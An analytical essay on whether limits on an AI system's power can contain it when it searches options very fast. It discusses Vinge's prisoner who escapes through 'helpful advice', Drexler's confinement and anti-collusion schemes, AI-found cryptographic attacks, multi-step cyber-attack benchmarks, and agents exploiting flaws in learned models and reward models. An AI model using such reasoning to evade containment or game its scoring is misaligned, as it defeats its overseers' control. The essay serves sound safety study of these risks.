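# Whether limits on an AI system's power can contain it when it searches its options at very high speed

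## The claim that a fast enough search will get around any restriction

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system's effects within set bounds, even if the system would act outside them given the chance. Engineers attempt it with isolated computers, permission checks, and limits on what a system may send out and how much computing it may use. AI systems can examine possible actions far faster than people can, and one objection to all these methods is that a fast enough system will find some action its designers failed to rule out. If that is right, restrictions on an AI system's power can at best delay a failure of containment.

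A search is any process that generates possible actions or plans, evaluates them and keeps the best. Suppose two parents want their fifteen-year-old daughter off screens after ten at night, but she wants to finish a series. She is searching when she thinks of things she might do, weighs how likely each is to work, and picks the best. Her option space is everything she could do that evening, including things that neither she nor her parents have thought of. A chess program searches by listing moves. A system in training searches by trial and error, repeating whatever scored well, and a language model searches when it reasons through several plans before acting.

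A restriction is any limit on her actions, access or time. "No phone, laptop or television after ten" is a blocklist, which forbids the named options and permits everything else, including the old tablet in the cupboard. "After ten, books or sleep" is an allowlist, which permits only the named options. Both depend on her obedience. If her parents switch off the router instead, that is a barrier, a restriction that works whether or not she cooperates.

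She may also work out that a friend two streets away has a good connection and parents who go to bed early. What a person or system can work out is its capability. Its power is what it can bring about given its access, permissions and resources. Whether she gets into the friend's house is a matter of power, and depends on things like who holds the front-door key. A system can have great capability and little power. For example, a chess program that beats every human player cannot move a piece on a board in the next room. Faster search directly increases capability, but it increases power only where the system already has some way to act on what it works out.

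### The argument in five premises

Written out, the claim has five premises:

1. The option space is too large for the designers to list.
2. The restrictions cover what the designers listed.
3. A fast search covers more of the option space than the designers did.
4. It will find an option that no restriction covers and that serves its goal.
5. The system will take that option.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier states the fourth plainly. In *When AIs Start Hacking*, Schneier (2021) wrote that AIs "will invariably stumble on solutions we humans might never have anticipated", and that some of those solutions will subvert the intent of the system. He expects this because AIs do not share the context, norms and values that people take for granted, and so look in places where people would not. This reason has little to do with speed, since a slow search by such an AI could produce the same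 surprises.

The argument is weak in the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Premises 1 to 3 compare how much of the option space each side has looked at, while premise 4 is about whether a particular kind of option exists where the search looks. Let S be the options the search examines, R the options the restrictions block, and U the options that would serve the goal in a way the designers would have forbidden, had they thought of them. The claim needs at least one option that is in both S and U but not in R. If U contains options outside R, a larger S is more likely to include one. If R contains all of U, the search will not find such an option however large S becomes.

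Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails for a system with very few possible actions, such as a program that can answer only yes or no to a question. Even that program has about a million possible sequences of answers over twenty questions, so the number of options grows quickly. The second fails when a restriction does not depend on a list of things to block. Parents who switch off the router cut off the phone, the laptop and even a tablet they forgot was in the cupboard, because all three need the same connection.

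Premise 3 fails when a search is quick but narrow. The daughter could spend all night on a thousand guesses at her father's passcode without once thinking of the friend. Raw speed is a poor guide to how widely a system searches, partly because judging one option can take many calculations. According to ORNL Review's *Turning AI into something we can trust* (2025), the Frontier supercomputer performs 2 quintillion (2 followed by eighteen zeros) calculations a second. If judging one plan took a trillion calculations, Frontier could judge two million plans a second, but they might all be variations on one bad idea.

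Premise 4 fails if no uncovered option exists, or if the system knows too little about the barrier to recognise one. Premise 5 requires the system both to rank the uncovered option above everything it may do openly and to have the power to carry it out. The daughter might prefer to keep the agreement, or she might have a perfect plan but lack the key.

### Vinge's prisoner

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted machines of greater than human intelligence, which he expected between 2005 and 2030. Speed is central to his reasoning. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, through trials in the real world. People can run trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

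Vinge wrote his passage on confinement in reply to K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on molecular machines. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and were a threat. On Vinge's account, he believed people could confine such machines physically or by rules, then examine and use their results safely. Vinge compared this to the hope of the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Drexler had added "a dose of caution", but Vinge thought this was not enough and called confinement "intrinsically impractical".

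Vinge offered a thought experiment against physical confinement. You are shut in your house with a limited data connection to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over some years of your own time, Vinge wrote, "there is little doubt" that you could come up with "'helpful advice' that would incidentally set you free". At that ratio, a master who spends one minute reading a message gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years for the prisoner.

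Much of the story's force comes from its choice of prisoner, a human being who already understands doors, masters and advice, wants to leave, and can send messages to people willing to act on them. The prisoner's speed supplies premise 3. Most of premises 4 and 5 comes from making the prisoner human, and for the rest Vinge offers only the picture itself and the words "little doubt". Human prisoners with decades to think seldom think their way out of a well-built prison, so time alone cannot explain why the escape seems likely.

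The helpful advice is the strongest part of the passage. The masters open the door themselves because they follow a suggestion without seeing its consequences, so the escape does not require a flaw in the walls. Any system whose answers people use has this kind of escape route. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a lightly revised version of the essay, replaced the advice with "a way to escape", which is broader but no longer explains how the escape would happen.

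Vinge answers the other half of Drexler's view, building rules into the machine's own mind, with a different kind of argument. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also produce a device "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous models. Earlier in the essay he had argued that the military, economic and even artistic advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban merely lets someone else get there first. He may well be right, and this is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that restrictions will spread. But he accepts that strict rules could work on the machine that has them.

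### Fast thinking and better thinking

In the same passage Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind, which retellings of the prisoner story often leave out. He called a mind that is merely faster than a human's "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what more. To show that the difference matters, he imagined speeding up a dog's mind and asked whether "a thousand years of doggy living" would ever produce a human insight. He allowed that the answer might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up.

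A similar distinction exists in ordinary computing. According to a Fortune (2023) article on the limits of AI, a computer's power depends on how many operations its hardware performs each second and how efficient its algorithms are. Weak superhumanity increases the number of operations per second without changing the method of thinking.

The dog example counts against the general claim because speed helps only a mind that could eventually think of a way past the barrier. The family dog could sit by the locked front door for a thousand years without thinking of a spare key, while the daughter might think of it in ten minutes. So "fast enough" has no fixed meaning unless we specify what kind of mind is searching and what it would have to understand. Vinge thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering strong superhumanity, which means he did not regard his prisoner as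 the worst case. He also did not claim to know what a strongly superhuman mind could do to a barrier.

### Drexler's case for confinement

*Engines of Creation* (Drexler, 1986), the book Vinge cited for Drexler's view, is mainly about molecular manufacturing. It describes a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb in which people could build and test dangerous self-copying machines. Sensors and a diamond shell surround a work space no wider than a human hair, and any attempt to break through sets off a charge that destroys the contents. Only information can leave. Drexler conceded that no fixed wall would hold against large-scale, organised malice, but he thought the laboratory safe because a space that small has no room for anything large-scale.

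The design limits the power of the machines inside through size and materials, so nobody has to list what they might try, and premise 2 does not describe it. But the design lets information out, which is harmless when the contents are molecular tools and much less safe when they include a mind that can write advice.

Drexler assumed the same millionfold speed advantage for AI as Vinge did but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. He wrote that systems that think that fast "will have more time for second thoughts", and that the parts of a system that weed out bad ideas can be as fast as the parts that propose them. Automated engineers working a million times faster than people could put a million years of design work into defences in one year. He argued that not every system had to be trustworthy, so long as some were and those helped people plan precautions against the others. This plan depends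 on the defenders first having a trustworthy fast system that they can use to guard against an untrustworthy one.

He later tried to do without it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people can get reliable answers from a group of systems even if they trust none of them individually. Drexler (2025), in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, reprinted the argument and set it within a larger division of labour. Some systems compete to propose plans, others compete to find fault with them, people choose, and specialised agents carry out the steps under supervision. The obvious danger is that the systems collude. Drexler's answer is to make collusion hard:

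- use many systems, with different histories and opposed objectives;
- let them communicate only through narrow channels;
- give them single decisions in place of repeated dealings, and little shared knowledge of their situation;
- arrange matters so that one defector is enough to spoil the scheme.

He traces the idea to about 1990, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish it, so it is older than Vinge's essay.

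In Vinge's house, the masters would then have many equally fast prisoners who cannot talk freely to one another and who gain by exposing bad advice. Some of those checking a prisoner's work would therefore be as fast as the prisoner. Drexler's arguments from elementary game theory and the way human organisations operate show that collusion is not inevitable. But the prisoners checking the advice might still fail to recognise that it was harmful, and an engineer would have to create and maintain the conditions Drexler lists.

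Drexler also doubts premise 5. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* quotes his observation that every intelligence people have known evolved, and that survival was a precondition for everything else in evolution. Vinge's prisoner wants to be free because the prisoner is a person. An AI system need not have that wish, although a quite different goal could still give it a reason to leave.

### The main positions

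Vinge held that confinement fails in practice and that competition defeats strict rules. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2014) call proposals to limit harm by constraining an AI's behaviour misguided, and want safety engineering based on what humans value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom recommends containment only as a supplement to work on a system's goals. Drexler thinks that people can safely use very capable systems they do not trust if they divide the systems' roles and limit their communication. Advocates of formal verification want barriers backed by a machine-checked proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, so that the barriers hold however many of those inputs a search tries. Some writers argue that a designer who expects a system to look for a way out should not run that search at all.

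## What more speed adds to a search

A language model can need hundreds of trillions of operations to propose and judge a single plan. It writes its plans in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for each of its active parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. At a trillion operations a second, it would write five tokens a second, about as fast as most people read.

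Current AI chips are far faster than that. Nvidia rates its Rubin chip, presented in January 2026, at up to 50 quadrillion low-precision operations a second (a quadrillion is a million billion). At that rate, the same model would produce at most 250,000 tokens a second. If proposing and judging one plan takes 1,000 tokens, that allows up to 250 plans a second on one chip and 25 million a second in a data centre with 100,000 of them, far faster than any team of designers can list forbidden options.

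Most of this speed comes from working on many plans at once. To add one token to a single line of reasoning, the chip has to read every active parameter from memory, and Rubin's memory delivers about 22 trillion bytes a second. At half a byte per parameter, that allows about 440 tokens a second, or roughly eighty times human reading speed. Engineers can speed up a single line by splitting the model across several chips, but the gains shrink as the chips spend more time waiting for one another. Vinge's prisoner thinks a million times faster than his guards. Today's hardware is more like a large crowd of prisoners, each thinking perhaps a hundred times faster. This helps more with trying many separate ideas than with a plan in which each step depends on how the last one turned out.

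### How far ahead a faster search can see

Most plans have several steps, and the number of possible plans multiplies with each one. Suppose there are 35 choices at every step, about as many as a typical chess position offers. There are then 35 one-step plans, 1,225 two-step plans and 42,875 three-step plans. With b choices per step there are bᵈ plans of d steps. A search that can examine N plans, and has no idea which are promising, gets as far as the depth at which bᵈ equals N. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

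d = log N / log b

A search that examines a trillion positions a second covers 8.64 × 10¹⁶ positions in a day. With 35 options at each step, it reaches a depth of about 11 steps, which is the logarithm of the number of positions (16.9) divided by the logarithm of 35 (1.54). A computer a thousand times faster adds 3 to the first logarithm, which adds a little under 2 steps, so a day's search reaches about 13 steps instead of 11.

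| Choices per step | Steps reached in a day at a trillion positions a second | Steps added by a thousandfold speed-up | Steps added by a millionfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56 | 10 | 20 |
| 35 | 11 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 250 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 1 trillion | 1.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Vinge's million-to-one speed advantage therefore adds about four steps to a search with 35 choices at each step. That may still be enough to matter. A designer who examined one position a second through a working year of 2,000 hours would cover 7.2 million positions, enough for every four-step plan and some five-step plans. The machine covers every plan up to about eleven steps. Raw speed makes the difference when the shortest way round a restriction is of intermediate length. A slow search will also find a two-step way, such as fetching the old tablet from the cupboard and switching it on, and the designers should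 have found it too. Neither search will find a thirty-step way by enumeration if nothing along the way indicates progress.

### Guessing a key

Guessing a secret key is the purest case of enumeration. A key of n bits is a string of n zeros and ones, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys. In a well-designed code, a wrong guess reveals nothing about the right key, even if only one bit is wrong, so wrong guesses can't guide the search toward it.

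At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 64-bit key takes about 213 days. Trying every 128-bit key takes about 10¹⁹ years, several hundred million times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would need 18 seconds for the 64-bit search and still need ten trillion years for the 128-bit search. The defender can cancel this speed-up by adding 20 bits to the key, with hardly any noticeable extra work for its owner.

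If every barrier were like this, the claim that a fast enough search gets around any restriction would be false, since no physical computer would be fast enough. But the calculation assumes that the attacker has to guess, and it doesn't show whether another method would take less computation.

### Searches that skip most of the options

Good searches leave most options unexamined, and some can be skipped safely. Once a chess program has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the other replies to that move. Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed in 1975 that, if the program looks at the best moves first, this rule cuts the number of positions it must examine to roughly the square root of the total. The day's search then reaches 22 steps instead of 11 without missing anything. Without the rule, reaching 22 steps in a day would require a computer nearly a hundred quadrillion times faster.

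Learned guidance lets a search skip more options, but with a greater risk of missing a good one. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which trained its network to estimate which moves deserve attention and who is winning. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, David Silver and colleagues (2018) matched it against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess program. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time, when it examined about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Examining fewer positions did not save computation, because AlphaZero's network, which ran on specialised chips, needed far more arithmetic to judge each position well.

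A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 choices at each, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences of moves. In 2016, DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's move-choosing network, without looking ahead at all, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games for each move.

The option space is larger still in matrix multiplication. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues, 2022) turns the search for a quicker method into a single-player game. In most of the interesting cases, the player has more than 10¹² options at each step, so by the table above a blind search would hardly get past the first step. Their system, AlphaTensor, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices in 47 steps, in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The best earlier method, which had stood for fifty years,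 needed 49.

A guided search can also skip the one option that matters. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to look for blind spots in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, though it was weak enough to lose to human amateurs. KataGo had learned to overlook a kind of position that the opponent could create. So a system and its designers may each miss options that the other finds, even if the system searches far faster.

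### HAWK

The father's phone has a four-digit passcode, which allows 10,000 possibilities. At five seconds a guess, the daughter would need almost fourteen hours to try them all. If she suspects that he used a birthday, she can try all 366 dates in about half an hour at the same speed. She is then using structure, meaning any regularity that lets a search rule out options without trying them.

In 2026 AI systems began to find structure of this kind in codes that experts had already examined. HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, and is designed to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years in a competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly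 $100,000. One researcher helped, mostly by managing the project. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it to attack HAWK. Nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently. The model read the literature, ran experiments and found one.

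Anthropic described the result as halving the key's effective size, which sounds milder than it is. A scheme has 64 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2⁶⁴ steps, so halving the bits reduces the number of steps to its square root. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the estimate fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a little less than a full halving of the bits. One idea thus cut the work by a factor of about 67 million, a larger gain than Vinge's millionfold speed-up would have given. TweakTown's *Claude AI cracks post-quantum security test in under four hours*, which muddles some details of the research, put a full key recovery at about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. With the previous best attack, the same server would have needed some 28,000 years.

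The computation the attack needs still grows exponentially with the size of the key, so the larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to break. Doubling the key size would restore the intended strength but remove much of what made HAWK attractive, and its designers withdrew it from the competition (Wetmore, 2026, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*).

Several AI agents worked on the problem together, and two of them looked into the idea that led to the attack. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other made it work. A search can generate the right option and still discard it, so extra speed helps partly by letting the system reconsider ideas it misjudged.

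### What the model did with a billion tokens

Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES-128 scrambles its input in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to judge the full cipher's safety margin. Anthropic had the model look for a better attack on seven rounds. The early runs found nothing because the model had concluded that such a heavily studied cipher had nothing left to find, so more speed would not have helped. It began looking for new ideas only after a researcher wrote that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and so do not try. Later, the researcher had to redirect the model when it drifted back towards easy attacks and at one point proposed switching to another cipher.

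Once it started looking, the model took about a week and a billion tokens to find an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best. Older attacks had to try 256 possible values at one stage. The model discovered a way to compare results that gives the same answer whichever value is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess it.

A billion tokens covers few options, at most a million if each idea takes 1,000 tokens. If the model had 100 billion active parameters, which is only a guess, writing those tokens took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. Even if each blind guess at a key took only one operation, that many operations could try every possible 67-bit key but almost none of the possible 128-bit keys.

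The improved attack remains useless in practice. It requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second, and it does not work against the full ten rounds. The model did better against a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It does not work against the real cipher, which has 24 rounds.

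Some schemes have much more structure to find than others. CryptanalysisBench is a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that academics built with Anthropic. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the five models tested on it broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones. A designer cannot tell from a key's length which group a scheme belongs to.

### RSA-896 and the value of plain engineering

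An RSA key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who can recover them can break it. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that researchers set two factoring records within 16 days in September 2026. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to set the second by factoring an 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which anyone can check with a single multiplication.

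Each factor has 135 digits. There are more than 10¹³² primes of that length or shorter, so nobody could find the right one by trying them in turn. Weis used the number field sieve, which relies on structure that mathematicians discovered decades earlier. It collects a huge number of smaller numbers that factor easily and combines them to find the factors of the large one. *New RSA number factored* estimates that this method makes the 862-bit number behind the earlier record about as hard to break as a 74-bit key.

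Claude's part was to adapt existing factoring software to run on graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), so about 1,100 chips were busy on average. According to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026), the gain came from coordinating computing capacity and involved no new algorithm.

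This kind of gain is real and fairly predictable. By the usual formula for the work the number field sieve requires, a 1024-bit key takes about thirty times as much work as RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years. An organisation with a thousand GPUs could finish that in under a year. A 2048-bit key takes some 30 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or about a trillion GPU-years. Faster hardware and better engineering therefore threaten 1024-bit keys, but the main threat to 2048-bit keys is a better factoring method.

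Searches do find better methods. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures made with them. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remained secure.

### Weaknesses that were there all along

HAWK was a candidate not yet in use, but in December 2026 the same thing happened to codes that people rely on. Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in codes that help secure internet traffic. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

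They did not name the affected codes either. US agencies confirmed that the discoveries affect some systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), and the National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government networks to move to newer codes faster. The agency identified neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure a large share of web traffic, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). The agency's guidance does not say that anyone has broken or weakened them.

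This is the best evidence so far for the general claim about fast searches. AI-assisted searches at two companies independently found a gap in the restriction that specialists had missed. But the searches did not succeed everywhere. These weaknesses do not affect the new standards that NIST recommends, which are based on different mathematics.

A separate set of results from Anthropic did concern the mathematics behind those standards, and it shows how a better method can be useless at the key sizes people use. The company found a quantum attack for which the computation needed grows much more slowly with key size than it does for earlier attacks. Outside cryptographers examined the work in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that, at the key sizes in the standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the older attacks,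 which are themselves far from feasible. They expect others to improve it, but do not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice.

Anthropic also reported that it had found no better attack on lattices that lack the extra algebraic structure the standards use for efficiency. CIRG treated this as some evidence that codes built on those lattices are secure. A failed search is good evidence of a barrier if the searcher was capable and made a serious effort. The early AES runs, in which the model gave up in advance, would have been almost worthless as evidence.

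### More computing at run time

Developers can also make a system search more by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 63% with 1,000 attempts and more than 99% with 5,000. Faster hardware allows more attempts in the same time, but this doesn't help if p is zero, as it may have been for Vinge's dog.

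Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) measured this on real software faults in *Large Language Monkeys*. One model fixed 15.9% of the faults with a single attempt each, and with 250 attempts each it produced at least one working fix for 56%. Automatic tests could identify the fixes that worked. On mathematics problems without such a test, the researchers had the system choose among its own answers by majority vote or with a second model as judge. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, and often failed to select the right answer when the system had produced it.

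*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, covers tasks closer to containment. It tested AI agents on simulated networks where an attack takes many steps in sequence. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase in the budget added roughly the same number of steps, as in the tree formula, and the researchers saw no sign of progress levelling off. Better models made a larger difference. On a simulated company network with 32 steps, the average number completed on 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 with a model from August 2024 to 9.8 with one from February 2026. A cap on computing that holds back one model may therefore be far too high to hold back its successor.

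All these searches could check their own results, for example by running a program's tests or multiplying two factors together. A contained system may have no such check. If it can find out whether a plan works only by trying it on the real barrier, each attempt runs at the barrier's speed, however fast the system thinks between attempts, and people may notice. To use its speed, the system has to test its plans elsewhere, on a copy of the barrier or a good enough model of it.

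## What a search must know about a barrier to find its flaws

A search can judge a plan with a model, which is anything that predicts an action's results, or by carrying out the plan and seeing what happens. The daughter uses a model when she lies in bed imagining how each way out of the house would go. She searches by trial when she creeps downstairs to find out which steps creak.

Suppose the back door has not locked properly since last winter, and she does not know. She could compare ten thousand plans in bed and assume in every one that the back door is locked. Thinking faster would not correct that assumption, but she could discover the fault by pushing the door once. Her search did examine the option that no restriction covers, but she rated it badly and discarded it because she believed the door was locked. So premise 4 holds only if the search knows enough about the barrier to recognise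 such an option, or can test the barrier.

### Searching in a model

A chess program has a perfect model of the game because it calculates with the game's actual rules. Models of anything messier contain errors. They can miss real flaws, like the back door, and include flaws that don't exist. A search tends to settle on the imaginary flaws because it keeps whatever scores best.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent to play a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. They first recorded random play and trained neural networks on the recordings to predict what would happen next. Then they trained the agent entirely inside this learned copy of the game. In early runs the agent found loopholes that the real game didn't have, moving in ways that stopped the copy's monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed.

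The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. The researchers could also adjust how random the learned copy was:

| Randomness setting of the copy | Average score in the copy | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the least random copy of the game, the agent's score was almost perfect, but in the real game it did slightly worse than an agent that moved at random, which averaged 210. More training in that copy could hardly have helped, because the agent's score there had almost no room to rise. Extra randomness made the copy's errors harder to rely on, so the agent had to learn to dodge, and the best real score came from training in a copy that was harder than the real game.

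Researchers put up with this problem because learning from real experience takes so much of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from AI research, points out that learning in the real environment can take millions of samples. *RENEW* (2026) says that planning in a learned model needs far fewer real interactions, but that its main weakness is exploitation of the model's errors.

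Some of this weakness is unavoidable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another when the second is really better. If a system may choose any policy, including ones that change over time, every model that ranks policies differently from reality gets at least one pair backwards, except when all policies come out equal. The theorem does not establish how large the mistake is, or that the search's first choice is among the policies the model gets wrong. The paper also shows that a system can avoid serious reversals if it plans only a limited number of steps ahead.

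Long plans are riskier because errors build up. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, a four-step plan goes as predicted 81% of the time and a thirty-step plan only 21%. The survey *World Models* (2026) lists this compounding among the most important problems in the field. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little sign of exploitation on one simulated task, probably because its method looks only a short way ahead and replans after every real step. A contained system can replan this way only if it can act on the real barrier and see the result.

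### How good the best-looking plan really is

Suppose a search scores each plan, and each score is the plan's true value plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all the plans, the winning plan's error tends to be positive, because a plan is more likely to win if its error raises its score. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

The effect is easiest to see with a barrier that has no flaws. Every plan is then equally useless, and the winner is simply the plan with the largest error. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the bound

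average of the largest error ≤ σ √(2 ln N)

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* reports that the winner's error averages about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. The bound on this average is 5.3 for a million options and 7.4 for a trillion, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, the actual averages are about 4.9 and 7.1. A millionfold speed-up like the one Vinge imagined would therefore make the best-looking escape plan look about two standard deviations better, even though none of the plans works.

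Most barriers are not perfect, and some plans really are better than others. The reliability of the scores, λ, is the share of their variance that comes from true differences between plans:

λ = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

Here σ_V is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_X that of the errors. If the true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, λ is also the share of a plan's apparent advantage over the average plan that is real. Eric Neyman (2023) works through two cases in *How much do you believe your results*. Half of the apparent advantage is real when σ_X equals σ_V, and a tenth is real when σ_X is three times σ_V.

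Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the winner's average overestimate as σ_X √(1 − λ) m_N, where m_N is the average largest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. The rest of the apparent advantage is real, and it comes to σ_V √λ m_N. In units of σ_V, the winner's real advantage is then:

| Plans compared | Errors as large as the true differences | Errors three times as large |
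|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| A million | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| A trillion | 5.0 | 2.2 |

More search helps in both columns, so speed is still useful despite the optimiser's curse. But in this example, cutting the model's errors to a third helps about as much as a billionfold increase in speed. A search that uses the better model to compare a thousand plans does about as well as one that uses the worse model to compare a trillion.

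A system can correct for the curse by shrinking each score towards the average, shrinking the less reliable scores more. It will then no longer overrate its best plan. If all the scores are equally reliable, however, their order stays the same, and the correction doesn't help the system identify which plan works. If some are more reliable than others, the correction favours plans the system understands well. The system must also estimate how large the errors are, which is hard for an unfamiliar barrier.

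#### When very large errors are common

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one, where the winner's error can grow far faster as the number of options, N, increases. For example, if errors of twice the size are one-eighth as common, the largest error grows as the cube root of N. Going from a million options to a trillion then makes it a hundred times larger, whereas with normally distributed errors it would grow by less than 50%. Correa and Romero (2021), in *On the asymptotic behavior of the expectation of the maximum*, give a short proof that the largest of N independent errors grows, on average, more slowly than N if the errors have a finite mean. They also show that no tighter general limit exists.

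In that situation a faster search may gain nothing. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied a search that accepts only plans scoring above a steadily rising threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of the plans' true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the accepted plans ends up no better than that of a plan chosen at random. If the errors have light enough tails, the average true value keeps rising for as long as better plans exist.

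*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when errors are normally distributed, an extreme error is so improbable that a very high score most likely comes from a fairly large error combined with a fairly good plan. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the score more likely comes from one enormous error. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that score the answers of language models and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed case may be uncommon in practice.

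The assumption that errors are independent of the plans is harder to defend. A model is usually least accurate about plans unlike anything it learned from, and a wide search turns up many such plans. When errors depend on the plan, the chosen plan can be worse on average than a random one, which cannot happen when they are independent.

Gao and colleagues (2022) observed a decline of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one scoring model in place of human raters and trained other models to imitate it. As they optimised answers more strongly for an imitation's score, the original model's score rose and then fell. Independent errors of the kind they analysed would have slowed the rise but not reversed it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that others have found the same rise and fall in training methods that use no separate scoring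 model. So a fast search that relies on a poor model of its barrier can settle on a worse plan than a slower search would.

### Searching by trial

A system that can test plans on the barrier itself needs a much less accurate model of it. Agents in training have exploited simulator bugs that nobody had told them about, because a simulator allows huge numbers of tries and failed tries have no consequences. Real barriers differ in how many tries they allow, how long they take to respond and what happens after a failed try.

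Suppose a system spends a minute preparing each try and the barrier takes a minute to respond. The system gets 720 tries a day. If it thinks a million times faster, it gets almost 1,440, and thinking even faster cannot take it past that number.

How much each try reveals also matters. A wrong guess at the father's four-digit passcode rules out one code in 10,000, so the daughter would need about 5,000 guesses on average if every code were equally likely. If the phone showed her which digits were right, ten guesses would be enough, since she could try 0000, then 1111, and so on. A barrier that shows why a try failed can therefore help a slow search more than a large increase in speed would.

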